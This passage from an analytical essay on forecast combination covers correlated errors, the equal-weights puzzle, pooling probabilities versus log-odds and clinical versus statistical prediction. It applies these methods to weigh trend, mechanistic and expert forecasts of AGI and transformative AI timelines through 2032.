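w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a trend has a typical error of 1, a panel of experts has a typical error of 1.5, and the correlation is 0.5. Then w₁ = (2.25 − 0.75) / (1 + 2.25 − 1.5) = 0.86, so the trend gets 86 percent of the weight. The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.98, which is only 2 percent better than the trend alone. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

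| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the trend | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.8, the expert panel gets a negative weight. If the experts nearly always err in the same direction as the trend, but by more, then the gap between the two forecasts helps to estimate the trend's error. Few forecasters would use a negative weight, and they would need to know the correlation very precisely to do so safely.

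For n equally good forecasts with the same correlation between every pair, the plain average has a variance of

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three independent forecasts cuts the variance by two thirds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three cuts it by only about a quarter, and adding more forecasts can never cut it by more than 40 percent. Combining trend extrapolation, mechanistic argument and expert judgment would then reduce the variance only as much as averaging about 1.4 independent forecasts. A correlation that high is plausible for technology, since in the energy comparison for 2019 both the experts and the trend models were too pessimistic about five technologies out of six.

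A good forecast can add nothing when combined with another. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) tested a statistical model of Italian football on 2,660 matches. The model picked the right result 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for base rates and 54.8 percent for the betting market's final prices. Combining the model with the market left accuracy at 54.8 percent and the score for the probabilities unchanged to four decimal places. Presumably the bettors had already accounted for whatever the model could detect. Someone who gives an expert panel and a trend a third of the weight each should check how much the panel's forecast relies on the same trend.

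### Why equal weights are hard to beat

To use Bates and Granger's formula, a forecaster has to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts. Forecasts combined using the resulting weights are often less accurate than a plain average. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015).

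Much of the evidence comes from forecasting competitions, in which many methods predict the same data series. In the first competition run by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which used 1,001 series, the simple average beat the individual methods. Wang and colleagues report that in the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. They also cite a 2013 study of growth and unemployment forecasts in which few schemes beat the average.

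Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained the puzzle in 2009 by the error in estimating the weights, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts. When the best weights are close to equal, estimating them costs more accuracy than it gains. The size of the cost is easy to work out for two forecasts with normally distributed errors. Estimating the weight from m independent past outcomes multiplies the best possible variance by

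1 + 1/(m − 2)

In the example with typical errors of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5, equal weights give 1.23 times the variance of the best possible weights, so estimated weights do better once the forecaster has seven past outcomes. If the typical errors are 1 and 1.2, the ratio is only 1.045, and the forecaster needs about 25 outcomes before estimated weights do better. The energy researchers had six outcomes that weren't independent.

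*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes more of the puzzle to the forecasts themselves. Each model's estimates vary so much by chance that even large differences in the weights can have no detectable effect. If that is right, two people who give a trend 40 and 55 percent of the weight will usually not be able to tell from the results whose choice was better.

The puzzle has exceptions. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two beat the plain average. Equal weighting also makes sense only if every forecast is worth including. In the table above, averaging the trend with the panel at a correlation of 0.5 gives a larger error than using the trend alone. A forecaster with a short record should therefore drop the forecasts that are plainly bad and weight the rest about equally.

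### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Pooling means merging several probability forecasts into one by a stated rule. The obvious rule is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability. If one source gives 1 percent and another gives 10 percent, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2 percent.

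Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give similar results for moderate forecasts, but very different ones when one source is nearly certain. Forecasts of 30 and 60 percent combine to 45 percent under the first rule and 44.5 percent under the second. Suppose, however, that in 1902 a forecaster who had followed the glider pilots gave powered flight within ten years a 50 percent chance, while another, relying on Newcomb's argument, gave it 0.1 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 25 percent, but averaging the log-odds gives 3 percent, so the overconfident forecast almost determines the result.

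The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities partly on these grounds. It also argues that this rule is correct when one of several models is right and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. Commenters replied that one can rescale the results to total 100 percent, but then the probability of an event depends on which other events the forecaster asked about.

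A commenter gave a lottery as a counter-example. Nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The average probability is about 1 percent, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Averaging log-odds gives about one in 20 million. But if the tenth person had looked up something the others hadn't, the average probability would be nearer the truth, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which case it is. Stine's extrapolation to near-infinite speeds is a similar case in technology. Physics had all but ruled out such speeds, and averaging that near-zero probability with the one implied by his curve would still have given them a substantial chance.

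Theory can justify averaging either log-odds or probabilities under the right assumptions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) proves that averaging log-odds is exactly right when two sources with independent evidence each report log-odds twice as large as they should. If each has evidence worth odds of 4 to 1, starting from even odds, each reports 16 to 1. The average is also 16 to 1, which is what the two pieces of evidence are worth together. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the averaged probability never has a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores. If two forecasters give 10 and 50 percent and the event happens, they score 0.81 and 0.25 (lower is better), for an average of 0.53, while the pooled 30 percent scores 0.49. The pool can still score worse than the better forecaster, as it does in this example.

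Despite that proof, the same paper favours averaging log-odds for repeated runs of an AI forecaster, because this did better in its tests. Part of the benefit came from runs that had failed and defaulted to 50 percent, and that part is no reason to use the rule on people. But other evidence supports the rule. One commenter on the essay simulated well-calibrated experts who had watched the same process for different lengths of time, and found that averaging log-odds did better. The commenter added that Metaculus data favour log-odds, or the median, on single yes-or-no questions.

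The two rules therefore suit different disagreements. A panel of informed people who each hold some of the evidence is closer to the Metaculus case. A trend and a mechanistic argument that contradicts it are usually rival accounts, at most one of which is right, so averaging the probabilities works better. For dates, this means averaging the probabilities for each year. If one model puts an event in 2028 to 2032 and another in 2045 to 2055, averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges as possibilities, while averaging the medians gives a date around 2040, which is unlikely under both models.

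### Judgment against formulas

Psychologists have studied a related question, whether an expert should have the last word over a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared the forecasts that clinicians made about individuals with those of simple statistical rules. Recht (2025) describes the earliest of his cases in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, gave one point for each favourable one and added them up. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same kind of cases:

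| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for everyone. Later studies mostly supported Meehl. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions by William Grove and colleagues, the formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of cases, and the two were roughly equal in 48 percent. The clinicians were clearly better in less than 6 percent. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions was slightly more favorable to clinicians, who did better in 10 percent.

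Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers set up the contest. The clinician and the formula get the same data, and the winner is the one with the better average score. Suppose that a share q of the people with a given set of facts go on to reoffend. Someone who gives all of them the probability p gets an average Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so the best possible forecast is the past rate, as long as the future resembles the past. A clinician with the same facts can at best match it. This explains the direction of the finding, but it took the experiments to show that clinicians' extra insight didn't make up the difference in practice.

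Technology experts often have information that isn't in the data, so business forecasting is a closer comparison. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where planners could change a computer's forecast. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large changes helped most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

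An earlier working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives details for three manufacturers and a retailer. "Small" and "large" here mean below and above the median change:

| Change to the forecast | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
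| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Planners probably made large changes to forecasts when they knew something definite, such as a coming promotion, and small ones on a hunch. The retailer's small upward changes did worse than changes in a random direction would have. Even when planners had good information, they tended to overreact to it, and the bias grew with the size of the change.

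Some of the planners' success came from having a weak formula to improve on. At the retailer, assuming that sales would stay at their latest level gave smaller errors than either the computer's forecasts or the planners'. Correcting a bad trend line can make a person look skilled, but the remedy is a better trend line.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception when a fact is decisive but too rare to appear in past data. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A sensible forecaster would ignore the table and put the chance that he goes near zero.

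Meehl still insisted on checking how often people were right when they claimed such exceptions. Suppose a share f of the claims are real broken legs, which always keep Glotz at home, and on the other Fridays he goes 90 percent of the time as usual. Predicting that he stays at home is right in f + 0.1(1 − f) of the claimed cases, and sticking to the table is right in 0.9(1 − f). Overriding the table is more accurate only if f is above 4/9, so nearly half of the claims must be real.

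People claim exceptions far more often than that would justify. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts, and exceptional circumstances can't have been that common. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any special information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept adjusting even though a screen showed them that the changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money. Every case has some unusual feature that a person who knows the case well can find.

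The parallel sequencing machines already on sale in 2007 were a real "broken leg" for the trend in the cost of a genome, meaning a fact that justified departing from the trend. Most of the chip industry's "red bricks", technical requirements with no known solution, were false alarms because engineers found a substitute.

### A test for disagreements

These results suggest four questions to ask when a trend, an argument and a panel of experts point different ways.

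Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they are about the same event. If one is about what AI can do in a laboratory and another is about how many jobs it takes over, the forecaster should use an estimate of the delay between the two to convert one forecast into the other, or keep them separate.

How a forecaster should use a mechanistic limit depends on whether it applies to the whole indicator or only to a part that engineers could replace. A limit on the whole indicator is a boundary and shouldn't go into an average. In the battery example from the start, the trend gave $59, the experts gave $75 and the metal cost $70. Averaging the trend and the experts gives $67, which is below the limit. If the metal has no substitute, the forecaster should move all the probability below $70 to $70 or higher. If another chemistry could replace it, the limit only means that progress needs a new chemistry,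 and the trend may well continue.

An argument can justify changing the central forecast if its inputs have been measured, as the Wrights had measured lift and Newcomb had not. If its answer depends on a guess, such as how quickly better AI makes research easier, the argument is mainly a reason to widen the forecast's range.

If the experts know something that isn't in the data, they should be able to name it, as the sequencing engineers could name their machines, and ideally say when it will show up in the data. If they can offer only a feeling that progress will slow down, Meehl's answer applies, and the forecaster should look up how often such feelings have been right. Where nobody has kept a record, the panel's forecast deserves some weight, but less than a fully independent source would get.

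In the clock-speed forecasts of 2001, the trend and the industry's plan both concerned processor speed, and the plan mostly extended the trend, so the experts added little. The argument from leakage applied to every transistor, engineers had measured its inputs, and no substitute was ready, so the test favours it over the plan's forecast for 2016. These questions are easier to answer in hindsight. In 2001 a reasonable person could have hoped that engineers would find a different switch within fifteen years, which would have made the test's result much less definite.

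Often no forecast is clearly best. The forecaster then returns to roughly equal weights, with less weight on sources that share evidence. The forecaster can also combine methods, as in the energy method that uses expert judgment about a design and historical rates of progress.

### From sales and clinics to rare events

A sales planner forecasts next month's demand for hundreds of products and soon learns the actual demand. A parole board sees thousands of similar men. People forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead have neither quick feedback nor many similar cases, so some experimental results carry over to their work better than others do.

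The arithmetic of correlated errors applies to any forecasts. The case for equal weights is stronger for long-range technology forecasts, because there are hardly any past outcomes to estimate better weights from. The finding that small adjustments make forecasts worse probably carries over too. Even planners who get monthly feedback read patterns into noise, and forecasters who wait twenty years for an outcome have less chance to learn to avoid this.

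The planners' sales forecasts were too high, but experts in other fields are not always too optimistic. Experts on solar power, wind and AI benchmarks expected too little progress, while experts on nuclear power expected too much. A correction that always shifts expert forecasts in the same direction would therefore have to be based on evidence from the same field.

Meehl's main result is the hardest to apply to technology forecasting, because it needs a past rate that still holds. As Recht notes, formulas become unreliable when the population changes, and if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the clinician nor the formula has a good basis for prediction. An event that has never happened has no past rate, so the forecaster has to use judgment, rather than a formula, to choose a comparison such as earlier industrial revolutions or the growth of computing power.

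A lasting break in a trend also becomes more likely as the horizon lengthens. If the chance of one is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one within twenty years is 33 percent. A long-range forecaster should therefore widen the range of dates, even without knowing what might break the trend. The range should widen in both directions because a break could speed progress up, like a new sequencing machine, or slow it down, like a stall in clock speeds. To move the central date, the forecaster still needs to identify a specific cause.

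## Weighting the three for transformative AI

Few people have directly forecast the transition Karnofsky defines. Most published dates are for related milestones, such as AI that outperforms office workers or AI that does its own research. These dates range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they refer to different events.

### Expert dates for AGI

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with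 a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, but there is a 20 percent chance that it won't. Multiplying the forecast probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. It is also unclear exactly what the experts were forecasting, because a footnote in the institute's report describes a system that beats top human performance on most such tasks, but the footnote doesn't mention cost.

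The same panel answered a question closer to transformative AI. Experts gave, on average, a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11 percent chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35 percent, well above the median of 20 percent for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be due to a few very high answers, which raise an average more than a median. Experts may also think that AI can transform society before it beats professionals at every job.

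The largest survey of AI researchers is older. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compare them with earlier rounds. The table shows the year by which researchers gave each event a 50 percent chance:

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation |
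|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Experts' forecast date for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release, having moved by only one year in the previous six. Sarma and colleagues suggested that slow adoption explains the gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but it shouldn't, because both questions told people to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

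The form of the question mattered nearly as much. Researchers asked for the year when AI would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, questioned people who had also answered in 2016 and found that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Specialist forecasters also change their dates often, and they tend to revise in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known forecasters. Several moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. They were presumably reacting to the same new models, so a dozen of their forecasts are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones.

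### Forecasts from inside AI companies

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that Anthropic's wording varies between "we expect" and "could emerge as soon as". Redwood Research treated the prediction as a claim of about 50 percent probability and put its own estimate at about 6 percent.

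Its main reason was trend extrapolation from METR's data, which implied that AI systems would complete 16-hour tasks half of the time by the end of 2026. That is far from automating a company's engineering. Redwood Research also calculated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent, because engineering is one of several inputs.

The trend underestimated progress, since METR's November figure was about a working week. During 2026, Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

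Company leaders' recent forecasts have been better than their incentives suggest, though their desire for investors and customers to believe in rapid progress is still a reason to discount what they predict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

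That rule gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031 for Anthropic's forecast, which looked about two years ahead. This is a large extrapolation, because the rule is based on much shorter-range forecasts. Also, during a period of fast progress, people who always predict fast progress will look like the best forecasters, whatever their skill.

### Extrapolation and its missing causes

The AI Futures Project argues for giving trend-based models a large weight. Its best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and it sees little reason to defer to experts who disagree with one another and mostly haven't thought much about AGI forecasting. Results of the researcher surveys change with the wording of the questions, which supports the complaint about experts. The claim about extrapolation fits Fye and colleagues' archive and the energy forecasts, at least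 for dates.

Yudkowsky objects in the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a forecaster can extrapolate a graph correctly and still get the event wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without bringing human-level AI. Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at any given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

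The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an error of a given size moves the forecast date by fewer years when growth is faster. In the dialogue, Moravec says that being wrong by two orders of magnitude would move the date by about seven years. At that rate, a mistake of six orders of magnitude would move it by 21 years. Effective compute, which also covers some of the progress in knowledge, has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, so the same mistake would move the date by less than six years. This answers Yudkowsky only if growth stays that fast and more effective compute is what AI needs.

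Forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their models' forecasts using their own judgment. In the summer of 2026 their model gave a 70 percent chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. The project reports that Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. That is the same as giving 80 percent of the weight to the model and 20 percent to a sceptic who puts the chances at 20 and 40 percent.

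Kokotajlo's experience complicates the group's view of intuition. He wrote his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely from intuition, and he regards it as one of his successes. In December 2025 he moved his dates later, mostly because he trusted the model over his intuition, but he moved them earlier again during 2026. His intuition may have been better than the model, though nobody can score either until AI automates coding or clearly fails to.

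Forecasters who extrapolate also have to decide which trends can't last. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calculated from less than six months of data that Anthropic's revenue was growing 85-fold a year. At that rate, it would equal world economic output in early 2028. The reason to reject this projection is mechanistic, since a company can't sell more than its customers can buy.

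### Bottlenecks and adoption

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also starts from a revenue trend but expects growth to slow. He estimates that workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in jobs they can do remotely, and asks when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. He gives only a 30 percent chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years, and his median estimate is about 20 years.

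The difference comes mostly from how quickly growth slows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in the growth rate after each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10 percent | 10 |
| 20 percent | 15 |
| 30 percent | 26 |
| 50 percent (revenue grows by a fixed amount each year) | 127 |

Erdil considered a figure of about 30 percent the most plausible. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice more over the next quarter century. He also doubted that AI could significantly speed up its own development before it had automated a large part of the economy, because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments and real-world data.

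Some of the evidence since then counts against him. He saw no reason to expect AI companies to earn much more from each chip before AI had automated the economy. But by July 2026, Wiblin found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing for six months at a rate of eightfold a year, while the world's AI computing power was tripling each year. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen by half since December. METR's November estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled also points to an earlier acceleration than he expected. The bottlenecks could still slow progress, however, because a doubling is well short of the tenfold acceleration he was arguing against, and six months is short compared with the internet's 25 years.

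The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to find uses for it, make it reliable, reassign responsibility and satisfy regulators. Their best precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came some decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

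Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weak for AI research, which takes place in a few companies that own the AI and are eager to use it. AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, or let new firms replace the ones that adapt slowly. The argument therefore belongs in forecasts of economic change and isn't a reason to forecast a later date for a capability.

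### Starting from base rates

Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" asks what somebody should believe who knows only that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. It treats each year as a trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N and n years have since failed, a version of Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success within the next m years as

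P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then after 70 years of failure the chance of success in the remaining six is 6/375, or 1.6 percent. An extremely optimistic founder of the field, who gave even odds for the first year, would now put it at 6/77, or about 8 percent. Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by computation, which have grown much faster than the number of years. His central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036.

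The base-rate formula is attractive because forecasters can apply it equally to fusion power or a cure for ageing, and because it stops them from reaching 50 percent on excitement alone. But the calendar version gives a year when AI learned to play draughts the same weight as the year when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's base rate for the Millennium problems went wrong for much the same reason. Base rates are suitable when forecasters have no better evidence, but by 2026 they have a good deal of better evidence about AI.

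### A forecast for the end of 2032

The event to be forecast is an AI system meeting the panel's definition of AGI by 31 December 2032, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. The three inputs below are illustrative, and the arithmetic behind them shows what a forecaster would have to believe to arrive at them.

The trend-based estimate is 60 percent. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings from a time horizon of 40 hours. AI systems would reach an 80,000-hour horizon in early 2030 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in spring 2033 if it doubled every seven. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that they reach it by the end of 2032 and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that AI can do other office work equally well at the required cost. Multiplying the two gives 60 percent.

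The 80 percent figure is generous. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that when a system has a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts won't help with the tasks it never completes. The panel's definition requires 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation.

**The mechanistic argument gives AGI a 35 percent chance of arriving in time.** This assumes a 40 percent chance that AI research speeds itself up enough to overcome shortages of computing power and data, close to the 38 percent that Lifland's settings implied in December 2025. It also assumes that AGI has a 65 percent chance of arriving in time if this happens and a 15 percent chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 35 percent.

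**The expert estimate is 10 percent.** The end of 2032 is about halfway from the spring 2026 survey to 2039. If the panel's conditional probability rises evenly to 25 percent by 2039, it is about 12.5 percent at the end of 2032, and multiplying that by 0.8 gives 10 percent.

With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 35 percent and averaging the log-odds gives 31 percent. The historical record supports some departure from equal weights. With weights of 0.5 for the trend, 0.3 for the mechanism and 0.2 for the experts, averaging the probabilities gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.2 × 10, or about 43 percent, and averaging the log-odds gives about 40 percent.

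The trend gets the most weight because extrapolation has usually predicted timing better than opinion has, in the graded archives, in energy and in most recent AI forecasts. It gets no more than half because those successes were mostly forecasts of the same quantity that was extrapolated, whereas here the forecaster has to extend a trend in software tasks to every kind of office work. Long extrapolations can also fail badly, as they did for air speed records.

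Mechanistic arguments have been excellent when somebody had measured their inputs and poor otherwise. Researchers are only starting to measure the key input here, how strongly AI speeds up AI research, so a weight of 0.3 seems fair. The experts get the least weight because they have repeatedly underestimated AI and their answers depend so much on how questions are worded. In spring 2026 the median panellist expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030. If the usual gap between METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons held, AI systems had already done so by November. The experts still deserve some weight because the panel includes people who know the occupations that AI would have to master and that METR's tasks barely cover.

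The answer depends more on the inputs than on small changes in the weights. Giving the trend and the mechanism 0.4 each lowers the averaged probability only from 43 to 40 percent. The next table keeps the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Result, averaging probabilities | Result, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 30% to 75% | 28% to 50% | 26% to 48% |
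| Mechanism | 20% to 55% | 38% to 49% | 34% to 46% |
| Experts | 2% to 33% | 41% to 47% | 32% to 47% |

The trend's low and high figures are based on a 40 percent and a 100 percent chance that progress on software carries over to other work. The mechanism's are based on a 10 percent and an 80 percent chance that research speeds itself up enough. For the experts, the low figure is roughly the calendar base rate, and the high one assumes that the panel's dates move 13 years earlier, as the researchers' dates did between 2022 and 2023. The trend moves the answer most under either rule. Investigating whether AI that can do long software tasks can also do jobs outside software would therefore be most useful, and matters more here than whether METR's doubling time is three months or five.

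This is still a forecast of a capability. To turn it into one for transformative AI, suppose the 43 percent is spread evenly over six years, or about seven points a year, and that the economic transition follows AGI after a fixed delay. If the delay is two years, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2030 for the transition to happen by the end of 2032, and the chance of that is about 28 percent. If the delay is five years, the chance is about 7 percent. Two people who agree about AGI could therefore differ by a factor of four about transformative AI because only one of them accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

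### How the weights depend on the question

The same three sources deserve different weights for different events. These are judgments, and somebody else could reasonably move any of them by 0.1 or more:

| Question | Trend | Mechanism | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score at the end of 2027 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AGI by the end of 2032 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
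| US economic growth above 5 percent a year by 2040 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

When forecasting next year's score on a benchmark, the trend is in the score itself, and people who used arguments to justify departing from it have usually done worse. The main exception is a benchmark where scores are already close to the maximum, such as SWE-bench Verified, on which the best score in 2025 fell short of the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that only 87 percent of the problems had been solved by any model Epoch had tested.

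Automated AI research depends much more on feedback, so the mechanistic argument deserves as much weight as the trend. For expert judgment, a forecaster should ask insiders and then allow for their optimism, because Anthropic's staff can see how much of the company's research Claude does and a broad panel of economists and policy specialists can't.

The trends that point to early dates for faster economic growth do not measure the economy itself. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls reliance on benchmarks "fundamentally flawed" for predicting when AI will take over jobs. Erdil estimates that a trend closer to the target, such as labour's share of the US economy, gives a century or longer, but it could hardly reveal the effects of a technology this new. Forecasters therefore have to rely on arguments about adoption and bottlenecks, and on people who have studied earlier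 technologies. Erdil's median for automating remote work was around 2045, about 10 to 15 years before his median for US growth above 5 percent, which *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives as 2055 to 2060.

### Evidence due by the end of 2027

Results on METR's judgment tasks could change the forecast most. If AI systems can complete month-long software projects by late 2027 but still design tests that METR's researchers don't want to use, progress on software isn't carrying over to tasks that need judgment, and the 60 percent from the trend should fall towards 30. If the test designs become useful about as fast as the time horizon grows, the 80 percent assumption will look less generous.

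Redwood Research proposed counting Anthropic's forecast as false if AI is obviously unable to automate AI research by the start of July 2027. If the forecast fails, that would favour Redwood Research's original probability of 6 percent over Anthropic's presumed 50 percent by a factor of only 1.9 (0.94/0.5). If it succeeds, that would favour Anthropic by a factor of about eight (0.5/0.06) and would be a good reason to give company insiders much more weight.

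We can test Erdil's slowdown against the industry's revenue. If his 30 percent is right, each doubling of revenue should take about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Two or three doublings that each took the same time would be evidence against him, though a boom can grow steadily for years before it slows, as the internet boom did.

The most useful new evidence on the mechanism would be a measurement like METR's at a second company. If outside researchers found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress there too, the evidence for the feedback would no longer rest on one company's partly redacted data, and the mechanism could reasonably be given as much weight as the trend. If the estimate for Anthropic instead fell back towards 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, the estimated chance that research speeds itself up enough should also fall.

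The expert panel will probably move its dates earlier after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. A forecaster should then use the new dates, but check why the panellists moved before giving the experts more weight. If they moved because they had seen METR's chart, the trend already includes that evidence. Reports from lawyers, accountants or engineers on the panel that AI now does most of their own work well would add evidence that isn't in the chart.
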